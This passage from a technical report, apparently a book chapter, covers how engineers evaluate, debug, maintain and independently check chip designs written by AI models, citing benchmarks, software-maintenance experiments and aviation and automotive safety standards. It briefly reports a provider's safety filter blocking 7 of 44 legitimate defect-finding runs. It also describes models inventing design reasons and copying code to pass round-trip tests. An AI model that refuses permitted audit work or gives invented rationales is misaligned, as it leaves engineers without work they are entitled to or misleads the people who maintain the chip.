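The 98.7 percent figure is for very small circuits. *RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same round trip to more than 2,000 modules from open-source projects and public datasets, and required a proof that each rebuilt module was equivalent to the original. The explanation could not contain hardware code or be longer than the RTL. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 44.0 percent of the modules, and results dropped quickly for modules of more than 200 lines. For whole projects, where the explanation could be at most half as long as the code, the rebuilt designs passed 27.5 percent of the checks. Newer models may do better, but a high score on small circuits is weak evidence of how well a model can explain a real block.

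A failed attempt to rebuild a design from its explanation can help correct the explanation. In the system built by Chang and colleagues, one model writes a specification of the RTL and then rebuilds the RTL from it, and an equivalence checker compares the result with the original. If the two differ, the model receives an input sequence that shows the difference and revises the specification. In one example, the model described a counter's reset as asynchronous when it was synchronous. The checker found the mismatch, and the model corrected the specification in the second round.

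With DeepSeek-V3.1, this feedback raised the reconstruction score from 86.5 to 94.0 percent on VerilogEval and from 76.7 to 80.0 percent on RTLLM. Chang and colleagues withheld the checker's report from the model during rebuilding because the report can reveal parts of the original RTL. With that information, the model could have produced the right circuit even from a bad specification.

A rebuild can fail even when the explanation is correct, because the rebuilding model may have made a mistake or the explanation may have been ambiguous. An ambiguous explanation can also pass the test if a single rebuild happens to succeed. Tan and colleagues found that ten designs from one short description could behave in up to nine different ways, and they point out that repairing one design does not remove the uncertainty in the description. It is therefore safer to rebuild the circuit several times,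 preferably with different models.

### What a successful rebuild leaves open

A successful rebuild shows that the explanation and the rebuilding model's training were together enough to reproduce the behaviour covered by the tests or proof, but the training can make up for a poor explanation. A model given only "a fair arbiter for two clients" and a list of inputs and outputs might produce the usual design, including the reset value, and match the original exactly. An engineer who read the same words would not know which client wins the first tie. Wang and colleagues found that most explanations omitted something from a checklist of requirements, yet some of the incomplete ones still led to correct RTL.

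Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, who developed the round trip for software, proposed a way to measure this effect. They also ask the model to write the code from an empty instruction such as "TODO: Implement", and calculate

lift = success rate with the explanation − success rate with the empty instruction.

On a benchmark of short Python functions, the model DeepSeekCoder rebuilt 40.2 percent of the functions from its own explanations, 30.4 points more than it did without them. An older model, PaLM 2-S, rebuilt 8.3 percent, 0.2 points less than without explanations, so its explanations didn't help. For hardware, researchers could measure the baseline by giving the model only a design's list of inputs and outputs.

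Copying causes the opposite problem, because a model that recites the original code as its "explanation" gets a perfect score, as Allamanis and colleagues note. The hardware studies ban hardware code in explanations, which prevents direct copying but not translating the code into English. "Grant 0 is on when request 0 is on and either request 1 is off or `last` is on" contains no Verilog and is enough to reproduce the arbiter's first line perfectly, but it does not mention taking turns.

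The score may even favour explanations that are less useful to people. Wang and colleagues also let models explain circuits by writing Python programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Python explanations led to an equivalent module 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent for structured text of about the same length. A program is more exact than prose, but the engineer then has a second program to understand.

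A rebuild also cannot test whether an explanation gives the designer's real intent. Suppose an AI system writes that reset sets `last` to 1 "so that client 0 can load the start-up code". If the designer chose the value arbitrarily, the reason is invented, but the rebuilt arbiter will still be identical. An engineer who believes the explanation may then keep the reset value through several generations of chips for no reason. The judge does assess "design intent", but only by comparing the explanation with a reference text, which an undocumented circuit doesn't have.

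### How a fluent explanation goes wrong

Many wrong explanations are vague about the detail that matters. One module in Wang and colleagues' collection calculates a 16-bit checksum by combining data at bit positions 0, 5 and 12. GPT-4o wrote that "certain bits" were combined. That description fits thousands of different checksums, but a reader would probably accept it. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found similar omissions in descriptions of software, which left out an exact output text or a condition the program always maintained.

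Models may also describe an unusual design as if it were a familiar one. Another module added and subtracted, and set an overflow flag by its own rule. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the flag as ordinary signed overflow, then wrote a textbook formula that was wrong for subtraction. Models have many chances to make this mistake when they explain an AI-written design that departs from convention, such as the accelerator VerTQ.

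Explanations of speed need a separate check, because an equivalence proof ignores timing. Baartmans and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which of two outputs had the slowest path. One output combined four numbers with "and", and the other added three. The model chose the first, apparently because it had more operations, but addition is slower because of its carries. A timing report would have shown which output had the slowest path.

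Names can make an explanation look more insightful than it is. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in Python programs without changing what the programs did. GPT-4o recognized one program as Minesweeper when it had names like `check_won`. Without those names, GPT-4o described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Across a set of such programs, the average score of its summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7. Scores for summaries of programming contest solutions changed much less, because those solutions have short names anyway and their algorithms are easier to recognize.

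If hardware is similar to software, an AI system may recognize a standard multiplier in a netlist but only describe custom control logic step by step, without identifying its function. Newer software results are more encouraging. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that hiding names raised the share of target algorithms that models missed by 4 to 5 percentage points but also reduced false identifications.

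A wrong name or comment can do more harm than a missing one. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed disguised code. *Reversa* (2026) cites an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily do so. The rewritten arbiter had an outdated comment, "remember who was granted last", above logic that no longer used the grants. An AI system might repeat the comment in its explanation, and an engineer could take this as confirmation that the comment was correct. One precaution is to have the AI also explain a copy of the code with the names and comments removed, then investigate any differences between the two explanations.

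### Testing whether agents can use what they read

Researchers can also test an AI system's understanding of a design by giving it a job that requires that understanding. In HWRE-Bench, a November 2026 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, the agent receives a netlist, a layout or a black-box simulation model and must produce something the design files do not contain, such as a driver (the software that operates the circuit) or a repaired netlist. If a task asked only for equivalent RTL, an agent could submit the netlist itself and pass every check, so each task has to give a copied netlist a score of zero.

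The pilot used three original designs and two agents. Of its 148 runs, 101 produced a valid result. For some runs, the researchers restructured the agents' netlists without changing their function, to see whether this made them harder to understand.

| Task | Agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests that expose 8 planted defects in a netlist | GPT-6.1-sol | 9 of 14 |
| The same, starting from a layout | GPT-6.1-sol | 2 of 4 |
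| The same, with re-exported or restructured netlists | GPT-6.1-sol | 8 of 13 |
| The same, with original, re-exported or restructured netlists | DeepSeek-flash | 3 of 20 |
| Repair all 8 defects in a netlist | DeepSeek-flash | 24 of 34 |
| Write a driver for an undocumented circuit from its layout | GPT-6.1-sol | 1 of 2 |
| Find 8 bugs in a model whose contents are hidden | GPT-6.1-sol | 5 of 14 |

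Success rates in the separate trials behind this table ranged from 0 to 0.80. Restructuring the netlists had no clear effect on either agent. If larger trials confirm this, unusual gate arrangements may hinder AI readers much less than they hinder people. However, many of the repair runs scored close to perfect, which could have hidden a difference.

GPT-6.1-sol succeeded about as often as before when the reworded instructions led it to nearly stop analysing the gates. It spent 71 percent of its actions on writing instead, mainly to build a reference model from the specification. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a pass rate alone does not show understanding. Their driver task is a better test because it comes with no description of the circuit's registers. One of the two valid runs passed all 30 checks in 14 minutes, and the other passed 12 after 71 minutes.

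The failures were mostly omissions. In 26 of the 29 failed runs on the defect-finding task, the agent's tests missed at least one faulty version of the circuit that the researchers had kept hidden. Only four runs produced tests that rejected the correct design. Ten of the repair runs fell short of a perfect score, and the only defects they left unrepaired were the same two. An engineer could have confirmed every statement in these agents' reports without learning that something was missing. Repeating the repair task would also have been less reassuring than it seems, because the runs tended to miss the same defects.

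### Testing an explanation before relying on it

An engineer needs to know whether a particular explanation is right, but benchmarks only measure how a model performs on average. The simplest test is to use the explanation to predict what the circuit will do, then check the prediction in simulation. The engineer or fresh AI session making the prediction should see only the explanation. A model that can also see the RTL could work out the answer from the code, so a correct prediction wouldn't be evidence that the explanation is right.

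Suppose an AI system explains the arbiter with the 16-bit counter by writing that "in a tie, the client that has waited longer gets the memory". Predictions based on this sentence will be correct in any short simulation and fail only once the counter wraps round. Nothing in the explanation would lead a reader to test that case.

A stronger test is to turn the claim into a property and try to prove it. If a client that has waited longer always wins the tie, a client that keeps requesting never has to wait more than one cycle. An attempt to prove this for runs of any length would fail because of the counter, even if nobody had thought of the counter. Engineers can test many sentences in an explanation this way, including "the reset is synchronous" and "this register changes only after a grant". Sentences that no one can turn into a property or a prediction deserve more suspicion. Some are too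 vague to be wrong, and others give reasons, which only people or documents can confirm.

Engineers can also ask the AI system how a change to the design would affect it, which is the kind of question a maintainer will have later. For the rewritten arbiter, they could ask whether `last` would still record turns correctly if someone added `& ~hold` to the line for `g0`. The right answer is no, because `last` follows the requests. An AI system that has only repeated the comment is likely to answer yes, and a short simulation will show whether that is correct.

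Such a test needs unaltered designs too. Huang and Liu (2026), in *SpecRead*, made small changes to the RTL of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and tested whether a model could tell if each excerpt still matched its specification. They kept a change only if simulation showed that it affected the circuit's behaviour, and then identified the sentence in the specification that the new behaviour violated. The small model Ministral-3B reported a violation and pointed to the right place in 63 of 96 altered excerpts, but it also reported a violation in all 41 unaltered ones, so its reports were not evidence of real violations. The result is weak evidence about today's leading models, which are far larger, but the same controls would work for them.

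None of these tests measures whether an explanation helps people. In the reconstruction studies by Huang and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, every explanation was given to another model. To test explanations on people, researchers could give one group of engineers the RTL alone and another group the RTL with an AI-written explanation, then ask both groups to predict the circuit's behaviour and make a change to it. Some explanations should contain planted errors to test whether the engineers notice them.

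### Whether people still need to read

Engineers may not need to read circuits themselves if AI systems can do it reliably. In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small accelerator with about 1,900 gates. In under ten minutes, it extracted the netlist, worked out the main steps of the calculation and wrote RTL that matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated cycles. Trained students had needed about four hours to find and modify one mechanism in a netlist. An AI can also repeat the work whenever someone has a new question, so a company might not need readable code or up-to-date documents.

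Baartmans and colleagues consider a version of this argument in which AI surpasses people at every stage of chip design, making human-readable designs unnecessary. They reply that people will still have to oversee AI tools because the tools cannot guarantee correct or optimal results. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company doesn't need an optimal chip, and a proof tool can show that a particular circuit has a particular property however unreliable its designer was.

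Oversight is the better reason, because somebody has to judge the AI reader's answers. For questions like "can both clients get the memory at once?", engineers can use a tool to check most of the answer, and they lose little by not reading the RTL. But no tool can determine whether client 0 should be allowed to wait, because that depends on the display it feeds. A person also has to think to ask about the waiting time. People can therefore delegate much of the reading if they know the product and its requirements well enough to ask the right questions and recognize a bad answer.

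Anyone who depends on an AI reader also risks having a safety filter block its work. In the defect-finding task, the provider's filter stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 runs, apparently because looking for flaws in an unfamiliar circuit can resemble preparing an attack. Other runs with identical instructions went ahead, so the researchers could not predict which ones the filter would stop. A company that audits its chips this way needs another model or trained people as a backup.

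## Debugging and changing a machine-written design years later

A design can pass verification without anyone knowing how it works, since a tool can compare it with a reference or prove its properties. Maintenance requires more understanding, because an engineer who repairs or extends a circuit has to find the cause of a fault, predict what a change will affect, and keep everything else working. Years later, the people who commissioned the design may have left, and the AI model that wrote it may no longer be available.

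The faulty arbiter gives client 0 the memory even when no client has requested it. The fault is in the line `assign g0 = ~r1 | (r0 & last);`, and the rest of the RTL is the same as in the original. This arbiter can illustrate debugging and changing a design at three points in a chip's life.

### A bug found just before tape-out

If a test exposes the fault a week before tape-out, an engineer can correct the line in the RTL within a minute. This also corrects the register, because it follows the grants. But the layout is almost finished, and running synthesis again could rearrange gates throughout the block. The team therefore makes an engineering change order (ECO), changing as few gates as possible in the existing netlist and using a tool to prove that the netlist is equivalent to the corrected RTL.

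The obvious patch is a single gate that lets `g0` through only when `r0` is on. The unrequested grants stop, and the arbiter now satisfies "no grant without a request" as well as its earlier properties. But it still loses track of turns. In the faulty design, exactly one of the two grants was on in every cycle, so `last` never had to keep its old value outside a reset. Synthesis could therefore reduce the logic for its next value to `reset | g1`. With that logic, an idle cycle still sets `last` to 0 and so records a turn that client 0 never had. The patch also has to supply the missing case, using the corrected `g0`:

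```
last <= reset | g1 | (last & ~g0)
```

An equivalence checker would catch the incomplete patch, because with all inputs off and `last` at 1, the corrected RTL keeps the 1 while the patched netlist changes it to 0. But this check requires RTL that somebody can read and correct. An engineer with only the gates would have to notice that the patch lacks a case the faulty circuit never needed.

Even a small change can take days to check. ZipCPU (2021), a hardware design blog, describes adding a few lines to a chip design to record its internal state. Building a simulation for them took a day, and getting everything to work took another day or two. The new logic also caused timing errors, and every later change to the design required rerunning the new simulation.

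### A fault in a chip that has shipped

If nobody finds the arbiter's fault in time, its first sign may be a customer's corrupted data. Engineers can observe few of the signals inside a finished chip, so they usually have to reproduce the fault in simulation. When the processor built by Itoh and Kadomoto had a load-wait fault, for example, cycle counts and checksums from the FPGA board showed that it was slow but not why. Agents reproduced the slowdown in simulation and ran the older processor with the new software to rule out a software cause. They then traced the stored values and disabled parts of the design until they identified the predictor as the cause.

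Simulation is slow, however. On the final version of that processor, a benchmark that ran for 11 seconds on the FPGA took 3.9 hours in simulation, or about 1,300 times as long, including the time to build the simulation. At that rate, the deadlock that took up to 20 hours to appear on a manufactured chip could take almost three years to reproduce. Engineers therefore need some idea of the cause, so they can start the simulation close to the failure or give a formal tool a precise property to check.

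Once engineers know the cause of the corruption, they may be able to avoid it in software. An unrequested grant corrupts data when client 0 has left an old write command on its wires. A driver that controls the command could leave a harmless read there whenever client 0 is idle. An engineer who had noticed only that the corruption followed client 0's writes might instead add a delay after each write, which would create more idle cycles and make the corruption more frequent.

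A workaround is possible only if the hardware gives software enough control. For example, software could avoid the load-wait fault if the processor had a switch to turn off the predictor. Designers often include such switches as a precaution, although they do nothing in normal operation. An AI system that writes a design from a specification may leave them out if the specification doesn't list them, just as OpenAI's new processor designs could lack performance counters. A team that wants to diagnose and work around faults later should therefore require these features in the specification.

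### A new product from an old design

Several years later, the company may reuse the arbiter in another chip. Modern chips combine many blocks from different teams and vendors, and Baartmans and colleagues note that engineers may have to reverse-engineer any block with missing or poor documentation. The arbiter's specification does not cover idle cycles, so engineers cannot learn about the unrequested grants from it. The only trace of these grants is a seemingly unnecessary line in the old driver that sets an idle client's command to "read".

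Suppose the new chip replaces the memory with a queue that deletes each item when a client reads it. The unrequested read was harmless before, but now every unrequested grant to client 0 loses an item. To predict this, the engineer has to know why the old driver worked. A list of known faults would help, but the property "no grant without a request" would help more. If the company keeps that property with the RTL and marks it as failing, the next team will find the problem as soon as it runs the proofs.

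The original mechanism may also not work for a new product. With three clients, one bit can't record which of them had the last turn. The engineer then has to know that `last` is there to share the memory fairly, because keeping the old logic would not make the sharing fair.

### What engineers learned from Chisel and high-level synthesis

Engineers already work with RTL generated by programs. In the Chisel language, designers write a program that builds a circuit, and a compiler translates the circuit into Verilog. *A Hardware Co-design Workflow for Scientific Instruments at the Edge* (2021) cites studies in which Chisel greatly reduced the amount of code, usually without making the circuits slower. Google used Chisel for its Edge TPU, a small AI chip. The debugging accounts below come from developers of Chisel and related tools, who know the problem well but also have tools to promote.

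Zhang, Asgar and Horowitz (2022), in *Bringing Source-Level Debugging Frameworks to Hardware Generators*, call the generated RTL "usually incomprehensible". They reproduced a known bug in the floating-point unit of RocketChip, an open RISC-V design. One line of the Chisel source permanently switched on an input called `signaling`, which made the unit set the wrong error flags after comparing two numbers. This line is next to the comparison in the source, but in the generated Verilog the compiler had turned the surrounding conditions into chains of wires with names like `_GEN_36`. Some of the obscurity came from optimizations that save gates, such as merging repeated expressions.

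High-level synthesis has similar problems. *mu-grind* (Vahdatniya, Sharifian and colleagues, 2022) describes the generated RTL as inconsistent in quality and hard to understand. Nigam, Gyurgyik and Sampson, who built a debugger called Cider, point out that the translation loses information about the order of operations. Even when the source program states that one step follows another, a reader of the RTL has to work out the order from the registers that control the steps.

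Better names have helped engineers work with generated Verilog. Jack Koenig, a Chisel developer at the chip company SiFive, worked on making these names readable and stable. "You don't ship Chisel, you ship Verilog," Koenig says in CHIPS Alliance's *Inside the Evolution of Chisel*. Stable names especially help with maintenance, because old tests, scripts and ECOs refer to signals by name.

Another remedy is to link the generated code to its source. The debugger built by Zhang and colleagues uses a table that connects lines and variables in the Chisel program to signals in the Verilog. An engineer can pause the simulation at a line of Chisel and see the values under their original names. The debugger slows the simulation by less than 5 percent. Variables that the compiler has optimized away are missing from the table. A debug mode keeps all the variables, but makes the RTL larger and slower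 to simulate. *Tywaves* (2024) describes a viewer that shows recorded signals with the structure and data types of the Chisel source.

Brand, Cromjongh and colleagues (2025), in *ChiselTrace*, measured how much work such links can save. They changed a small processor's "exclusive or" instruction into an "or", which made a test program produce 9 instead of 8. Tracing the wrong value back to the fault with their tool took 19 actions, one for each statement. By hand it took 81, because they had to inspect 27 statements and counted three actions for each. The tool also reduced the code they had to consider from 298 lines to 62. However, they tested only one fault, which they had planted themselves, and they counted actions instead of timing engineers who did not know where the fault was.

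These links work well because they lead to source code that a person wrote and can read. The source of AI-written RTL may be only a short request. No sentence in VerCore's requirements document explains an individual wire, so a useful link would need to lead to something more detailed, such as the agent's design proposal or a derivation record. A compiler can also record the links as it applies its rules, whereas a language model may misidentify the sentence a line came from.

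Debugging tools can also become unavailable while the chips are still in use. *Allowing Software Developers to Debug HLS Hardware* (2015) mentions a debugger from 2003 that let users step through the source program while the circuit ran. It depended on a framework that had become obsolete, and by 2015 the debugger was no longer supported or available for download. Companies that expect to maintain a chip for decades should therefore keep the links between the source program and the circuit in a format they can read without the original tool.

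### Editing the design or generating it again

Chisel users normally change the source and regenerate the Verilog. A team could treat the specification it gives an AI system the same way. To add the `hold` signal, which makes the arbiter refuse client 0, the team would add a sentence to the specification and request a new arbiter. Nobody would have to understand the old RTL, and the specification would stay up to date.

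But a language model may also change parts that the new sentence doesn't concern, because a short description leaves many choices open. A new arbiter might let client 1 win the first tie, which the three-sentence specification allows. A product that relies on client 0 to load the start-up code first might then no longer start. Even if the behaviour stays the same, different registers can make the invariants in the old proofs useless, and different gates require new timing checks and perhaps a new arrangement of blocks on the chip.

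Editing the existing RTL preserves more of this work, but the engineer has to understand the part that changes and what depends on it. The specification also becomes outdated unless somebody revises it after every edit. Editing is usually safer for a small correction to a design that already works in silicon. Regenerating a module makes more sense when its mechanism has to change, as with the arbiter's third client.

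A team that regenerates a module can limit the damage by leaving the other modules alone and proving that the new version matches the old one while the new feature is off. For `hold`, the tool would assume that the signal is always 0 and compare the two arbiters from reset. This would show whether they pick different winners in the first tie. But the proof would not cover what happens after `hold` is turned on and then off again, so the team would also have to prove that a refused client gets no grant and that the record of turns changes only when a client uses the memory.

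Whichever method a team uses, it needs records that let its successors repeat the checks:

| What to keep | What engineers can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Specification, with reasons and known faults | Decide whether a behaviour is deliberate |
| Exact RTL and netlist of the manufactured chip, including ECOs | Reproduce a fault and compare a new version with the old one |
| Tests, reference model, properties, invariants and assumptions | Check that a change has not broken anything else |
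| Versions and settings of the design tools | Repeat the synthesis, simulations and proofs |
| Model version, prompts and later instructions | Find out how a choice arose, or try to generate the design again |
| Rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them | Avoid repeating a failed approach |

Itoh and Kadomoto kept many of these records. They also saved the software that ran on each processor, handover notes, and hashes, which are short codes that show whether a file has changed. Safety standards require some companies to keep certain documents anyway.

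The model version and prompts are the least dependable of these records, because a model can answer the same prompt differently and its provider may withdraw it. Information may also remain in a supplier's system, such as Design Conductor, a cloud service with its own memory of each customer's design. Krishna and colleagues say that these memories exist indefinitely, but a customer that plans to maintain a chip for 15 years would be wise to keep its own copy of anything important. With the exact RTL, the tests and the reasons behind the design, engineers could maintain it without the model that wrote it.

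### Experiments with AI-assisted software

The best controlled evidence on maintaining AI-assisted code comes from software. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 people, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI.

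The median time was 136 minutes for code from developers who had used AI and 173 minutes for code from those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was −0.079 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group tended to be faster. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI group's code, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate advantage or disadvantage. The two groups' code also received similar automatic scores for maintainability, 8.49 out of 10 for the AI group and 8.44 for the other.

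This is mildly reassuring about whether a stranger can work with the code, but less informative about coding agents, because the experiment took place in late 2024, before they were common. Borg and colleagues also cite a study of 806 software projects by He and colleagues, in which adopting the AI editor Cursor sped up development but also led to more complex code and more warnings from code checkers.

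People who use AI may also learn less about their own code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior developers who were using an unfamiliar Python library. According to a summary by the AI company Anthropic, those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01) and was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant.

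The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged at least 65 percent, while those who left the writing or debugging to the AI averaged less than 40. But only two to seven people followed each pattern of use, and they chose it themselves, so it may not have caused the difference.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with a coding agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The students with the agent did better on this task, but their understanding of their own code was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. Both groups then had to extend their games with only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but did worse once the researchers adjusted for the more accurate code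 it had started with. Students understood their code better when the agent had written it more simply.

Together, these experiments suggest that AI-assisted code may be no harder for a newcomer to extend, but that the original developer may be less able to explain it. This could matter a great deal in hardware, since the inspections at Hewlett-Packard usually began with an overview from the code's author, and a designer who had mainly approved an agent's work might not be able to give one. Software developers also report this concern. In the survey *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 percent named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge.

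Several differences make it risky to apply these results to chips. The maintainers in the Java experiment worked on a small application soon after it was written, while a chip team may return to a block after years. GitHub also has about 93 times as many Java files as Verilog and SystemVerilog files, according to Baartmans and colleagues, so models have had fewer examples of readable RTL to learn from. And nobody in these experiments asked the AI to minimize area or power, a request that in the arbiter produced shorter RTL that was easier to break.

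Other differences favour hardware. Chip teams routinely use equivalence checkers and property proofs, which would catch some of the mistakes that software maintainers make because they don't understand the code. A hardware version of Borg and colleagues' experiment could measure how much these tools help. Engineers would add a feature to human-written and AI-written RTL, with and without the tools, and researchers would measure the time taken and count the remaining faults.

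## Independent checking, safety standards and sign-off

If the same person or AI model writes both a design and the reference model or properties used to check it, the same mistake can appear in both. Companies therefore have a second party check the design.

According to the third sentence of the arbiter's specification, if both clients request the memory, "it goes to the client that did not have the last turn". Suppose an AI model writes the arbiter as if "last turn" meant the last tie, so the arbiter records only which client won the last tie. Client 0 wins a tie, client 1 then uses the memory alone, and then both request it again. Client 1 had the last turn, so the memory should go to client 0, but this arbiter gives it to client 1.

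If the same AI model also writes the reference model, the reference model will choose client 1 too, and the test will pass. The AI model's explanation, "alternates when both request", will describe the circuit accurately. A proof of the arbiter's two original properties will also succeed, because the arbiter never gives two grants at once and a client that loses one tie wins the next. To find the mistake, somebody has to reread the sentence and interpret it differently.

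### How shared mistakes weaken a check

Suppose the designer misreads 1 percent of requirements, and so does the checker. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same requirement with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases.

If the checker instead repeats half of the designer's misreadings, the probability is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or once in 200 cases.

Fifty times as many misreadings get through, although each party is as accurate as before.

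Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between the errors is *ρ*, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Repeating half of the misreadings corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. But even with a correlation of 0.1, a misreading would get through in about one case in 920, eleven times as often as if the errors were independent. When mistakes are rare, most shared mistakes come from the correlation.

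The probability that the designer and the checker both misread a requirement also can't exceed the lower of their two error rates. A checker who misreads only one requirement in 1,000 lets through at most one misread requirement in 1,000, even if the designer makes all the same mistakes. A more careful checker can therefore catch more mistakes than a more independent one.

A company can't easily confirm that its checkers are independent. By the 3/*N* rule for clean test runs, it would need about 30,000 requirements with no shared misreading to show that checkers misread fewer than one in 10,000 the same way. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software must be reliable enough for life-critical use.

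### Experiments with people and language models

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

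Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed on two of those inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Several students, for example, tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. They warned that their result came from one small program and did not prove that multiple versions are useless.

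Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the same specification. Of the 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language they tried, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Even among 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many agents had calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing those points.

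Taking a majority vote among three programs still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of that 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among versions of a program achieved less than half of the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote all the versions. Using different models therefore helps only partly.

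Pairing models from different families may help even less when the models judge claims instead of writing code. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. These models made so many mistakes that they would often have been wrong together even if their errors were unrelated. If each model erred only 1 percent of the time, the same drop in correlation would cut shared mistakes by about a quarter.

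Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong. They make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite. If each model accepts both statements, the models must share a mistake. For the arbiter, the claims could be "client 0 can win two ties in a row" and "client 0 can never win two ties in a row". The first is true, since client 1 may have had a turn between the ties. But if both models took "last turn" to mean the last tie, they would consistently reject the first claim and accept the second, and the method would miss their mistake.

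None of these experiments involved reviewing RTL, so they can't show how many misreadings a second model would catch in a chip design. They do suggest that a company shouldn't assume its checker is independent just because it came from another vendor. A proof tool differs more from the designer because it doesn't interpret English, but somebody has to translate the specification for it. An engineer who hasn't seen the RTL or the AI's plan could write the main properties and a few worked examples from the specification. For the arbiter, a three-cycle example would expose the mistake about ties.

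### What aviation and car standards require

Safety standards for aircraft electronics have long required independent checks. The main standard, DO-254 (ED-80 in Europe), dates from 2000. It sorts hardware by the consequences of failure, with level A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Two matching documents explain how to apply DO-254 to custom chips: *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Companies may use another method if the relevant agency accepts it.

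The FAA's objectives concern the finished device and the process behind it, and several bear directly on AI-written RTL:

| Activity | What the FAA asks for | What it means for an AI-written design |
|---|---|---|
| Checking requirements | Confirm that they are correct and complete, with an independent check at levels A and B | Somebody other than the author has to look for gaps and ambiguous wording |
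| Traceability | At levels A and B, review the links between the detailed design and its requirements | An AI can write the links, but a reviewer has to judge whether they are right |
| Unusual conditions | At levels A and B, state what happens in abnormal and boundary cases, including internal states | The requirements should cover an arbiter's 16-bit counter wrapping round |
| Test review | Confirm that each test suits its requirement and that the tests cover it fully | High code coverage is not enough |
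| Code coverage | At levels A and B, where a company uses it to analyse the design, explain any part the tests missed | Somebody has to understand the unexplained code |

At level C, a company must show that its detailed design follows its design standards, but it no longer has to meet the objective for reviewing traceability. The rules therefore require more understanding of a design when its failure would do more harm.

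Design tools need assessment too. A company can check a tool's output with an independent method, provided the method covers every error the tool could introduce. This is the most practical option for a language model. The company could instead try to qualify the model itself by showing that it is reliable enough for the job, but the FAA does not accept a design tool's past record alone as sufficient evidence. AI providers also replace their models often, so evidence about one version may be of little use for the next.

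An equivalence proof could serve as the independent check that a rewritten design functions the same way as the original. An AI system that writes tests and stops when coverage reaches a target needs scrutiny too, because the FAA treats it as a verification tool.

The FAA also warns that engineers who don't fully understand the internals of a bought-in block can introduce errors when they turn it into hardware. It says they should choose blocks whose documentation lets them understand all functions, modes and behaviour, and check that the supplier discloses known errors. These rules apply to commercial blocks that many customers use. RTL that an AI writes for one aircraft device has no such record of use and would have to go through the full process for custom hardware.

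For cars, ISO 26262 follows a similar principle. It has four safety levels, A to D, but here D is the strictest. Companies have to assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch the error. If it probably would, they need less evidence for the tool itself. At level D, the people who assess safety must be independent of the department that developed the product.

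### New guidance on AI

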